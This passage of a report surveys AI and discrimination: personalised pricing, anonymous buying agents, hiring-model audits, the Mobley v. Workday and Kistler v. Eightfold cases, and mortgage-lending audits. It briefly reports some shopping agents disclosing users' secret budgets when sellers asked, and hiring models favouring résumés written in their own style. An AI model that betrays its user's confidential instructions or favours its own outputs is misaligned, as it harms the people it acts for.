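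The passengers say that Delta broke contractual promises to charge them the lowest applicable published fare and to handle their data in line with its privacy policy. Because the lawsuit is not about discrimination against a protected group, they could win without showing that anyone paid more because of race, sex or age. A passenger filed a similar proposed class action against JetBlue in April 2026, after the airline's reply to a social media post raised suspicions, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Accuses JetBlue of Using Customers' Personal Data to Raise Air Fares* (2026).

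### An anonymous buyer

Sellers can't charge by who the buyer is if they can't tell who is buying. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Private Again*, argue that AI agents could hide the buyer's identity in ordinary shopping. The agent would use its own account, pay with a single-use card or cryptocurrency, and send the goods to a parcel locker. The seller would see a customer with no name, home address or history, and would have nothing from which to infer race or age.

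They also see a serious drawback, because the same anonymity would deprive victims of proof. To show disparate treatment, a customer usually points to a similar person outside the protected group who got a better deal, but every other customer would be an anonymous agent too. To show disparate impact, the customer needs to know how prices differed between groups, but the seller would have no record of which customers belonged to which group. US courts also dismiss a complaint at the outset unless it contains facts that make discrimination plausible. A customer would need the seller's records to find such facts, but would get those records only if the complaint survived.

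This argument about proof is overstated. If the anonymity works perfectly, there is no disparate treatment to prove. Disparate impact can still occur, since a hotel that charges more for step-free rooms charges Ruth more even if it doesn't know who she is. But Ruth can provide evidence without the hotel's help, because she knows that she uses a wheelchair and her agent can record every price it sees. Mukherjee and Chang say that no third party could assemble data on customers' demographics, but users could pool their agents' records and add their own demographic details. Investigators could also run paired audits with their own agents, because they decide what each agent reveals.

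Anonymity also doesn't guarantee a low price, because the price depends on who else is anonymous. In the thermometer example, suppose half of the anonymous buyers are rushed parents. The shop then expects to make $7.50 per buyer at $20 and $9 at $30, so it charges everybody $30. The rushed parents gain nothing by staying anonymous, and the other shoppers lose their lower price. If only a fifth are rushed parents, the shop expects to make $6.60 per buyer at $20 and $6 at $30, so it charges $20 and the parents save $10.

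Mukherjee and Chang expect the first users of such agents to be mostly wealthy and good with technology. Sellers would then aim their personalised prices at people without agents, including many who are already among the most exposed to discrimination. They suggest that governments could provide or subsidise private agents, as public libraries provide free internet access. A seller might also treat anonymity as a sign of wealth and charge anonymous buyers more, though it could equally conclude that a buyer with an agent is comparing prices and offer a discount.

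### What still identifies the buyer

This argument assumes an ideal agent. Mukherjee and Chang concede in a footnote that device fingerprints, payment data, a delivery address or links between visits could defeat the anonymity. A device fingerprint combines details such as browser settings and screen size that together can distinguish one machine from others. Ruth might have a book sent to a parcel locker, but she would probably want a wardrobe delivered to her home.

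A seller that can link a customer's visits may be able to set individual prices without knowing the customer's name. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) had language models act as merchants in a simulated market with 24 repeat customers. The models could recognise each customer but had no names, ages or addresses. In each round, they offered every customer a product at a price, saw which merchant won the sale and on what terms, and made notes on what that customer seemed to value.

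Claude Opus 4.6, the most profitable model, earned $2,976 over about 79 rounds, while GPT-5.4 earned only $266 with no reasoning and $1,936 with a lot. Even the best model made less than a third of the profit that a merchant with perfect knowledge could have made. A shopper whose agent used a new account for every purchase would prevent this kind of learning but lose loyalty points and an order history.

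Some sellers can't serve an anonymous customer. Banks are legally required to identify their customers, a lender needs the applicant's credit record to set an interest rate, and an employer has to know who it is hiring. Insurance prices depend on the customer by design, which is why the FTC treats insurance as an exception to shoppers' usual expectation that everyone is charged the same price. *Private Again* is mainly about shops, but its examples include lending, where its argument is much weaker.

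When a seller needs the buyer's identity only to complete the sale, a buying agent can withhold it until then. An airline needs Ruth's name to issue a ticket but not to quote a fare, so her agent could search without logging in and give her name once it has found a price. This would work as long as the airline keeps to that price after it learns who she is, which the agent can check.

### What the agent gives away by shopping

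An agent may reveal its user's willingness to pay through the questions it asks. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) describes an experiment with 720 conversations, in which a language-model agent shopped for wireless headphones by talking to a seller's agent for up to four turns. The researchers set each imaginary customer's willingness to pay at one of six levels from $50 to $500. Half of the shopping agents got a description of the customer that suggested this level without stating it, such as a consultant who travels often and wants reliable headphones for long flights. The other half got the exact budget and strict instructions to keep it secret.

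Another model then read each conversation and estimated the customer's willingness to pay. Alavi and Nozari fitted a straight line to the results:

estimate = a + b × true willingness to pay

If b is 1, customers who would pay $100 more get estimates that are $100 higher on average, and if b is 0, the conversation reveals nothing about what customers would pay. With the descriptions, b was 1.00, and with the secret budgets it was only 0.21. Removing every mention of the customer's job, lifestyle, possessions or money from the conversations only lowered the first figure to 0.93. An agent shopping for a student on a tight budget may deliberate over a $40 difference between two models, and the seller can infer from this that the budget is tight, even if the agent never mentions that the customer is a student.

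Individual estimates were wrong by $48 on average, so they were less accurate than a b of 1.00 suggests. That is a large error for a customer with $50 to spend. The researchers chose how much each imaginary customer would pay, and a language model guessed it, so the experiment may partly show that models share a stereotype of what consultants and students spend. A real consultant might be thrifty. The model made its estimates after the conversations had ended, so the experiment shows that a seller could learn how much a customer would pay, but not that customers paid more. It also did not test whether an agent reveals race, sex or disability.

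Alavi and Nozari argue that no privacy instruction can solve this, because the agent breaks no instruction when it shops as its user would. They propose changing the system instead, for example by adding an intermediary that separates the description from the conversation, though this would make the service less personal. Their results suggest that telling the agent less is a simpler partial remedy. An agent that knows only a price limit can reveal less than one that knows its user's circumstances. A price limit also reduced the gap between rich and poor users in the flight tests by Priyanshu and colleagues, so it may help against both the seller and the user's own agent. But the limit has to stay secret, and in the bargaining experiments by Zhu and colleagues some agents disclosed the budget when the seller asked.

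### Shops that refuse agents

Sellers that profit from knowing their customers have a reason to turn anonymous agents away. Mukherjee and Chang list several ways to do it, including banning agents in the terms of service, demanding proof of identity, and using puzzles designed to stop automated visitors. They think all of these are presumably lawful in the United States, because businesses can generally choose the terms on which they sell. Amazon went to court and obtained an order that temporarily kept Perplexity's shopping agent off its site, though that dispute was about unauthorised access, not discrimination.

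Mukherjee and Chang compare a ban on agents to the pass laws that once required free Black Americans to carry papers proving their status. The comparison is strained, because shops have ordinary reasons to block automated buyers, such as fraud and bulk buying for resale, and a ban applies to customers of every race. Their point is more convincing in the narrower case of a shop that personalises its prices and also requires every customer to log in, which removes one of the few ways to avoid those prices. Courts could reasonably take that into account.

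Retailers may also prefer customers to use the retailer's own assistant, which can identify them. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, an opinion article for the Capitol Forum, report that shoppers who used Walmart's assistant, Sparky, spent roughly 35% more than those who didn't. They attribute the figure to Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, on an earnings call in April, although Walmart doesn't normally report earnings in April. Owens and Law call the difference a "premium" and link it to surveillance pricing, but the figure compares different shoppers' total spending, not the prices they paid for the same goods. The difference may arise because people doing a large weekly shop are more likely to use Sparky.

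### Laws on personalised pricing

A New York law passed in 2025 requires sellers to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The National Retail Federation challenged the law as a violation of free speech, and a federal judge dismissed the case that October. Connecticut will require a similar notice from July 2027, but it will state that the seller increased the price, according to InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* (2026). New York's notice doesn't tell shoppers whether their price is higher or lower than other people's, and neither notice identifies the data the seller used.

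The FTC proposed a more demanding standard in August 2026. Sellers would have to state clearly that a price is personalised, the basis for personalising it, and the types of data used. A seller that didn't disclose this could be deceiving its customers, since most people expect the same price as anyone else shopping at the same place and time. InfoLawGroup expects the FTC to focus on sellers that charge more to people who are vulnerable, in a hurry or unable to shop elsewhere. The proposal describes how the FTC would enforce existing law, and the agency acknowledges in it that Congress has not given it the power to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances.

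Some states have gone further. New Jersey's governor signed a ban on surveillance pricing in July 2026, along with a one-year halt on new electronic shelf labels, as PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) reports. The ban applies only to groceries, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). It covers data that shops collect online or through cameras and sensors in stores. Maryland has also restricted the practice.

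New York's legislature also sent the governor a bill to ban individual prices for certain goods and services (Law360, *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk*). The New York City Council approved its own ban (Law360, *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*). In California, a bill was still before the legislature near the end of its 2026 session (CBS News, 2026, *California lawmaker pushes to ban AI-powered surveillance pricing before legislative deadline*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports the bill. The group considers such pricing one of the harms that follow when companies collect ever more personal data (Schwartz, 2026, *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*).

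One objection to such rules is their cost. At a Senate hearing described in *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026), Ferguson said that an earlier plan for federal rules on AI and algorithmic pricing would have created "staggering" compliance costs. InfoLawGroup also points out that it would be hard to explain the data behind each price without alarming customers, although customers might reasonably want to know if their data is used in ways that would alarm them.

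Another objection is that a ban also stops price differences that help poorer customers, as in the first broadband example. Lawmakers can exempt discounts to protect these differences, but the exemption also gives sellers a way round the ban. The thermometer shop, for example, could raise its advertised price to $30 and send coupons to everyone except the rushed parents.

Disclosure may become more useful as more people shop through agents. A busy shopper will probably ignore a disclosure beside the price, as people ignore cookie notices. An agent could read it every time, check the price again without logging in, and report any difference to its user.

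## Do language models screen job applicants fairly?

Whether language models screen job applicants fairly depends on the model, the task and the applicant's trait. When recent models decide whom to interview, they mostly treat applicants with Black and White names alike or slightly favour those with Black names, and many favour women. When they estimate salaries, they tend to give higher figures for men. There is much less evidence on age and disability, although the best-known lawsuit over hiring software is largely about age.

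### Fourteen models, one word each

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is a paired audit of 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. It used 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs at big US companies, with four pairs of applicants written for each, or 24,024 pairs in total. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or White. The models were given the role of hiring manager and one applicant at a time, and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview, with their randomness set to zero.

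The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, accepted applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. This is almost exactly the gap that Kline and colleagues found among large US employers. The two results are only partly comparable, because those employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, while GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 91%. Since the model rejected so few applicants, the 2.12-point gap means that it rejected those with Black names about a quarter more often than those with White names.

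Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favoured Black names, by 0.61 to 3.01 points. Two more favoured Black names by about 0.4 points, but those gaps are not significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The remaining four showed no significant gap in either direction.

For sex, Gao and colleagues compared 48,048 pairs on 13 of the models. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other 12 favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and two showed no gap. In this selection of their results, a positive gap means an advantage for White or male names:

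| Model | Callback rate | Race gap | Sex gap | Race pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68 | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

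The last column, which the paper underemphasizes, shows that GPT-5.4 mini gave the two applicants different answers in 7.4% of pairs, more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. It still looks like the fairest model here because those disagreements split almost evenly, 871 one way and 904 the other. GPT-oss-120b is a more extreme case, as nearly half of its callbacks went to an applicant whose counterpart, identical except for the name, was rejected. Gao and colleagues did not submit the same name twice, so some of this may be random variation that remains even at the lowest setting. Either way, an applicant who loses an interview like this has not suffered racial discrimination but has still been treated unfairly.

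GPT-oss-120b also called back far fewer applicants in the race test (13%) than in the sex test (45%), although the instructions were the same. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Why the gap reversed

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected for bias and then brought models closer to equal treatment. OpenAI's models fit this account. They went from favouring White names by 2.12 points to favouring Black names by 0.61 points, and then to no significant gap.

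The audit did not test this explanation. The models also differ in size, developer and original training text, and only one dates from before 2024. Bone and colleagues tested models before and after post-training, which provides better evidence and makes the explanation plausible for at least some models.

The link between racial and gender preferences is weaker evidence of a common cause than Gao and colleagues suggest. They report that models which favour Black names also tend to favour women, but the correlation between the two gaps across their 13 models is about 0.3, and it falls to roughly zero without GPT-3.5 Turbo. Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest preference for women and no significant racial gap, while Llama 3.1 8B has the largest racial gap and only a modest preference for women.

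A preference for Black or female names is no more acceptable than a preference for White or male names, as Gao and colleagues say. Acting on it would be disparate treatment of White or male applicants.

### More interviews for women, more pay for men

The preference for women disappears when models are asked to estimate salaries. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions kept the same work history, education and skills but differed in name, title, pronouns, a line about affiliations, and some deliberately stereotyped wording, such as "decisive" for a man and "empathetic" for a woman. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training.

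In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got the higher average salary. The difference ranged from $756 to $2,715 a year, or about 1 to 3%. Born and colleagues found differences in the same direction in salary advice, though the amounts here are mostly much smaller.

This result doesn't make clear whether the models were reacting to the applicant's sex or to the adjectives. To separate the two, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and gave some men the female wording and some women the male wording. They tested only four of the models this way because OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5. With the wording held fixed, a male name, title and pronouns raised the salary in three of the four models in the recruiter role, by 1.2 to 1.5%, but in only one in the expert role. Male wording raised the salary in every case when the name was held fixed.

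These two effects differ legally. Paying someone less because the heading says "Ms" is disparate treatment, while lower pay for people who call themselves empathetic is closer to a neutral rule. That rule would hurt women more if they describe themselves that way more often than men do. The experiment can't show how often women do this, because the researchers chose the words.

GPT-4o mini, which both studies tested, offered interviews to women 1.85 points more often than to men in the audit by Gao and colleagues. When Keita and colleagues used it as a recruiter, it estimated salaries $899 higher for the male versions, though the follow-up suggests that the wording explains this rather than the name. The contrast is clearer in DeepSeek's models, which favoured women for interviews but gave men higher salaries even when the wording was the same, although the two studies may have used different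 versions of the models.

One possible reason is that a salary estimate is a prediction about the labour market, where women earn less, while an interview decision is a judgement about the person, and developers have put more effort into making those judgements look fair. Neither study tested this explanation.

Racial differences in salary were less consistent. On average the Asian versions ranked highest and the White and Native American versions lowest, but each group had different affiliations, some of which could look professionally useful. The models also had trouble recognising some groups. When asked, they identified the White versions as White only 8% of the time, mostly because they said they couldn't tell.

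### Japan and India

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) found that language models scored Japanese résumés higher on average when they had female names. The researchers put 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format, gave each one 12 male and 12 female first names with the surname Sato, and had five models score them from 1 to 10 in Japanese. The female names scored 0.16 points higher on average, which is like giving one woman in six an extra point. They also scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture. If the models had simply repeated the prejudices of the society around them, they would probably have favoured men, since women hold only about 11% of management posts in Japan. GPT-4o had the strongest preference relative to the spread of its scores, and Llama 3.3 70B had no significant preference.

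Hoffstedde and colleagues also found that the advantage almost vanished when software removed the names. As they acknowledge, this had to happen, because the male and female versions were then identical. The result does confirm that nothing else in these résumés revealed the applicant's sex, though real résumés would often reveal it in other ways.

The careers in the study came from American résumés that Claude Sonnet 4.6 converted into Japanese ones, and none of the five models was developed in Japan. The study shows that the preference for women persists when the language and format change, but not how models would treat real Japanese careers.

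Roy and colleagues tested for caste bias in India by putting different surnames on résumés for 14 jobs. Some surnames were associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that the constitution protects, and others came from outside those groups. Four open models scored the résumés from 0 to 100, and the surname's category made no statistically significant difference to the scores.

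Scores for the same résumé sometimes differed widely by surname. When a résumé lacked two required skills, GPT-OSS-120B gave it 55 points under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". The study classifies Nadar as a Scheduled Caste or Tribe surname. With the missing skills added, both names got 85. In other pairs the Scheduled Caste or Tribe surname scored higher, and Roy and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the data, so they are not evidence of caste bias. They show that a change of surname can coincide with a difference of more than 20 points, which could decide whether somebody gets an interview.

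The same models' output was strongly stereotyped when they had no résumé to judge. When Roy and colleagues asked them to invent names for people in various occupations, 8 to 11% of the names came from the protected groups, which make up about 29% of the population. Almost none of the invented orthopaedic surgeons were women, while at least 91% of the gynaecologists were. A model can therefore encode a stereotype without using it to judge a detailed application, much as the mortgage model studied by Tripathy and Buckmann encoded race but approved both groups equally.

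### Why the audits disagree

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), the best-known older audit, found strong bias against Black applicants. It tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. An employer can rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of the job advertisement. The models favoured White names in 85.1% of the tests and female names in only 11.1%. A year later, in another study that Keita and colleagues summarise, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones.

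The results differ partly because they measure different things. The 85.1% is the share of tests in which White names came out ahead, not the size of their advantage, so it can't be compared with a gap of 2 or 3 points. The tasks also differed. An embedding model only measures similarity between texts and doesn't produce a decision about a person, and its developers may have had less reason to train it against bias.

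Even for chat models, results depend on whether the model gives a score or a yes-or-no decision. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from résumés to test whether the models' assessments would change. Nemotron-3-Ultra lowered its score for all 14 jobs, but its yes-or-no decisions became less favourable for only two. MiniMax-M3 still shortlisted one software engineer every time, although the résumé's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5. If removing three required qualifications doesn't change a model's decision, changing the name probably won't either. A small gap in yes-or-no decisions could therefore conceal a larger gap in scores, which would matter if an employer interviews only the top ten applicants.

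The context in a hiring prompt can affect results more than the choice of model. According to Keita and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates after adding realistic context to the prompt. Gao and colleagues used real advertisements but showed the models only the company, job title, location and date, not the duties or requirements. Their largest gap was about half that size, but real employers supply much more text.

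Differences between combinations of race and sex could explain some of the remaining conflict. Suppose that a model selects 50% of White men, 52% of White women, 48% of Black men and 54% of Black women for interview (invented figures). With equal numbers in each group, the rate is 51% for both Black and White applicants. An audit of race would show no gap, and an audit of sex would show that women do better, but Black men have the lowest rate of all. The study of 361,000 résumés found a pattern of this kind. Gao and colleagues could have checked for it in their test of sex, where every pair came in a Black and a White version, but they report only the combined results.

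Country probably explains less. The Japanese results for sex resemble the American ones, although no one has tested enough languages to be sure. Caste is harder to compare because it has no close American equivalent and a surname can be an unreliable sign of it.

### Disability and age

Glazko and colleagues (2024) tested for disability bias by adding awards and similar items to a résumé. Keita and colleagues report that GPT-4 ranked the résumé lower in this test when the award was related to disability, even though an award should help an applicant. The finding covers one older model, which may have changed since, but it suggests that somebody like Ruth could hurt her chances by listing an achievement that reveals her disability.

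Human employers are also a poor standard for fairness. A review of hiring experiments from 2005 to 2020, also cited by Keita and colleagues, found that employers discriminated against disabled and older applicants at least as severely as against ethnic minorities.

The most worrying evidence on age is still the shift against older applicants that Bone and colleagues found after post-training. The large audits of names can't confirm or refute this, because Gao and colleagues gave both applicants in every pair the same age, and Keita and colleagues kept age the same across all 12 versions of a résumé. Age is also harder to isolate than race. An auditor can signal race by changing only the name, but a 58-year-old normally has a longer career than a 30-year-old, and experience is a legitimate reason to prefer someone. If the auditor gives both the same short career, the older applicant seems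 to have decades missing.

### Applications written by AI

Models may also favour applicants who used a model to write their application. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) simulated recruitment for 24 occupations. Candidates who had used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés.

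If older people or people with little money use AI less, or use a different model from the employer's, the employer's model would disadvantage them by preferring its own style, even though using a chatbot is not a protected characteristic. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect. The preference also complicates audits. Hoffstedde and colleagues warn that Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have scored its own style more generously when it judged the résumés it had converted. This doesn't affect their comparison of men and women, because men's and women's names appeared on the same text.

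### Agents and the people who check them

All the audits in this section tested single answers. The closest test of an agent that works over several steps is still Gharat and colleagues' simulation of a recruitment agent they built. It covered only one design, so little is known about how real interviewing and sourcing agents treat different groups.

Leaving the final decision to a human, as employers often say they do, is a limited safeguard against bias. Roy and colleagues cite experimental evidence that biased recommendations from a language model change reviewers' decisions. Reviewers also can't consider applicants the agent never showed them.

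### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case also involves a central dispute over how much a human's final say matters. Workday supplies recruiting software to thousands of employers. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, complained about the company to the EEOC in June 2021. The agency dismissed his charge in November 2022, and he sued in February 2023, according to *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025). He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and that every employer turned him down.

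US employment law mainly covers employers, and Workday would not have been his employer. His first complaint called Workday an employment agency, and the court dismissed it in January 2024 because he had not alleged enough facts to support that claim. The law firm Proskauer explains that he then argued, among other things, that Workday was the employers' agent. "Agent" here is the legal term for a person or company that carries out functions an employer has delegated to it, not an AI agent.

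In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let this theory go forward. If Mobley's allegations were true, employers had delegated to Workday the traditional hiring task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. Several rejection emails he had received in the middle of the night helped support this. Law and the Workplace (2024) reports that the judge saw no meaningful distinction between software and human decision-makers for this purpose, because otherwise an employer could delegate discrimination to a program and the program's maker would escape liability. She added that many software suppliers would not count as agents, because employers delegate no such task to them.

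The EEOC had supported Mobley at this stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the decision established only that the case could continue.

In May 2025, Mobley won permission to invite other applicants to join his age claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". People must opt in to a collective action like this one, whereas a class action normally includes everyone who fits the description. Workday objected that employers use its features differently and that the applicants had different qualifications. Lin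 replied that the main question, whether the recommendation system disadvantages older applicants, was the same for all of them. She applied a deliberately low standard, and Workday could ask her to break up the collective once both sides had gathered evidence.

In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants in such cases. HR Dive reports that she also dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but gave the plaintiffs a chance to correct them. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing thought commentators had made too much of the order and summed up its effect as "not much".

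In June 2026, Lin allowed the corrected California claims to proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. She held that under California law, Workday can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is also liable. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) note in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the ruling could protect applicants who live and apply in other states. Lin also allowed the disability claim, which alleges that hiring software can use signs such as medical leave as proxies for illness. She threw out a new claim about Asian American applicants and a theory that Workday is itself the employer, because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add either one. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question, according to Law360's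 *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination collective, and the plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports from the filings that Workday asked Lin on 10 November 2026 to refuse to certify the classes and to dissolve the collective. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

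Workday argues that employers' own staff decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. It also says that applicants report the same rejections and silence whether they applied to the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features or to nearly 500 that had not.

As described, that last comparison is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most applications fail at any employer and people who join a lawsuit about rejection are not a typical sample. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants progressed at each kind of employer.

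The plaintiffs also lack important evidence. To win on disparate impact, they must show a significant difference between age groups and that Workday's system caused it. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained doesn't include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. No court has found that the software discriminates. The audits of language models can't supply the missing evidence, because they tested general-purpose models and not Workday's products.

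### Kistler v. Eightfold

Applicants in another case are making a claim that doesn't require them to prove discrimination. In January 2026, Erin Kistler and another job seeker sued Eightfold, whose software ranks candidates for large employers, in a California state court. They allege that Eightfold collects information about applicants, including some from outside their applications, and scores them from 0 to 5 on how likely they are to succeed in the job. They say this makes the score a consumer report, the same legal category as a background check.

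The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law, defines consumer reports to include information about a person's character or personal characteristics that is used to judge them for a job. An employer that wants such a report from an outside agency must tell the applicant and get written permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer must provide a copy, and the applicant can dispute mistakes. Kistler says she got none of these protections.

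The theory depends on whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, meaning a business that assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. Eightfold says it uses only data that candidates share or its customers provide, and denies scraping social media. If that is true, it can argue that it only supplies a tool employers use to sort the applications they receive. The plaintiffs would still have to prove what data went into their scores and that employers used the scores.

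A complete victory would entitle applicants to see their scores, which they could then compare across ages and races, but it would not show that the scores are biased. Applicants would also have proof that software had scored them, which Workday says most members of Mobley's collective lack.

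## Do language models treat credit applicants fairly?

Audits of language models that judge loan applications have produced mixed results. Several models from 2024 or earlier recommended refusing Black applicants more often than White applicants with identical finances, or charging the Black applicants more interest. The newest models mostly show small differences, which often favour Black applicants. Most of the evidence is about mortgages, because US lenders have to report what happens to mortgage applications.

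### Human and automated lenders

In 2023, lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home purchase loans, 12.0% of Hispanic White applicants, 9.0% of Asian applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants. These figures come from the *Summary of 2023 data on mortgage lending* by the CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance. Refusals have become rarer over the past twenty years, but whether they have become more equal depends on the measure. *Denial Rates and Homeownership Rates by Race, Ethnicity, Sex, and National Origin* (2025), from the nonprofit National Consumer Law Center, covers mortgages of every kind. The refusal rate for Black applicants fell from 36.5% in 2004 to 27.4% in 2024, and the rate for White applicants fell from 20.1% to 14.0%. The gap narrowed from 16.4 to 13.4 percentage points, but the Black refusal rate rose from 1.8 to 2.0 times the White rate.

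Raw gaps in denial rates between racial groups don't show how much lenders discriminate, because applicants' finances also differ. García and Garriga (2026), in *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data*, analysed more than 30 million mortgage applications to buy a home. Lenders refused 27.2% of Black applicants and 12.1% of White ones. Among applicants with similar finances who applied to the same lender, the gap was 7.8 percentage points. The public data contain no credit scores, so part of this remaining gap probably reflects differences in creditworthiness. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, cite two studies of confidential records in which characteristics unrelated to race explained most of the gap in approvals.

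Applicants can also fail to get a mortgage without being refused. In *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, Meehan and Park (2025) found that Black borrowers were 41% more likely than White borrowers to have incomplete applications, which never reach a decision.

Online lenders using machine learning also charged minority borrowers higher interest rates, according to Bowen and colleagues' summary of a 2022 study by Bartlett and colleagues. In the same year, Fuster and colleagues explained how a more accurate model can widen a gap. Suppose, with invented figures, that two groups have 100 applicants each. In group A, 70 people have a 5% risk of default and 30 have a 15% risk. In group B, 30 have a 5% risk and 70 have a 15% risk. An old model can't tell the two kinds of applicant apart, so it gives everybody the average risk of 10%. A lender that accepts risks up to 12% therefore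 approves all 200. A better model identifies each person's risk correctly, so the lender approves only 70 people from group A and 30 from group B. The gap in approvals grows from zero to 40 percentage points, even though the model wasn't given the applicants' groups. Whether such a gap is lawful is a question of disparate impact, and US rules on credit discrimination changed in 2026.

Removing race from a lending model can also make its estimates of borrowers' risk less accurate. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited a large US online lender, with access to all the data in its underwriting model. The audit compared the profit on loans to different groups, a test that originated with Gary Becker. If a lender charges one group more than its risk justifies, loans to that group should be unusually profitable. The results suggest that this lender's algorithm instead systematically benefited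 Black borrowers and men. The lender could correct the error by adding race and gender to its risk model, but that would break fair lending law.

### One applicant, two neighbourhoods

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models judge the same applicant differently in different neighbourhoods. It started with real applications from 2023 that lenders had refused, all for conventional home purchase loans in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas. Each home was in a census tract (a small area used for population statistics) where at least half of the residents were Black or Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian.

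For each application, the researchers wrote a second version that moved the home to a mostly White tract in the same metropolitan area. They chose the tract whose income was closest to the original tract's and accepted a difference of up to 10%. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same. The only two lines of the prompt that changed were those giving the tract's income relative to the metropolitan area and its percentage of minority residents.

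This produced 8,373 pairs. Four open models judged both versions in each pair under four sets of instructions, for a total of 267,936 evaluations. Each time, the model had to approve or refuse the loan and, if it refused, choose from the nine standard reasons that lenders report to the government.

The largest gap in refusal rates was for Hispanic tracts in New York. Under the basic instructions, Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of these applications and 34.0% of the same applications in White tracts. Agarwal and colleagues divided their results into 15 combinations of state and ethnic group, and Llama 3.1 8B's gap was statistically significant in all of them. The gap was significant in 13 for Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version with extra training in finance, and in 11 for Qwen2.5 7B. Mistral 7B had almost no gap, with small but significant differences in two.

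The other three sets of instructions tried to prevent bias. One told the model to be fair and obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending. Another told it to ignore the neighbourhood's population and other characteristics. The last gave it the role of a fair-lending examiner and warned that using neighbourhood demographics would be illegal. These are the average gaps in refusal rates, in percentage points:

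| Instructions | Llama 3.1 | Llama-Open-Finance | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Be fair | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that such instructions are unreliable. This is clearly true of telling a model to be fair or to act as an examiner, each of which widened the gap in three of the four models. But telling a model to ignore the neighbourhood worked better than the paper suggests, narrowing the gap in three of the four models and more than halving it in Llama 3.1.

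### The reasons for refusal

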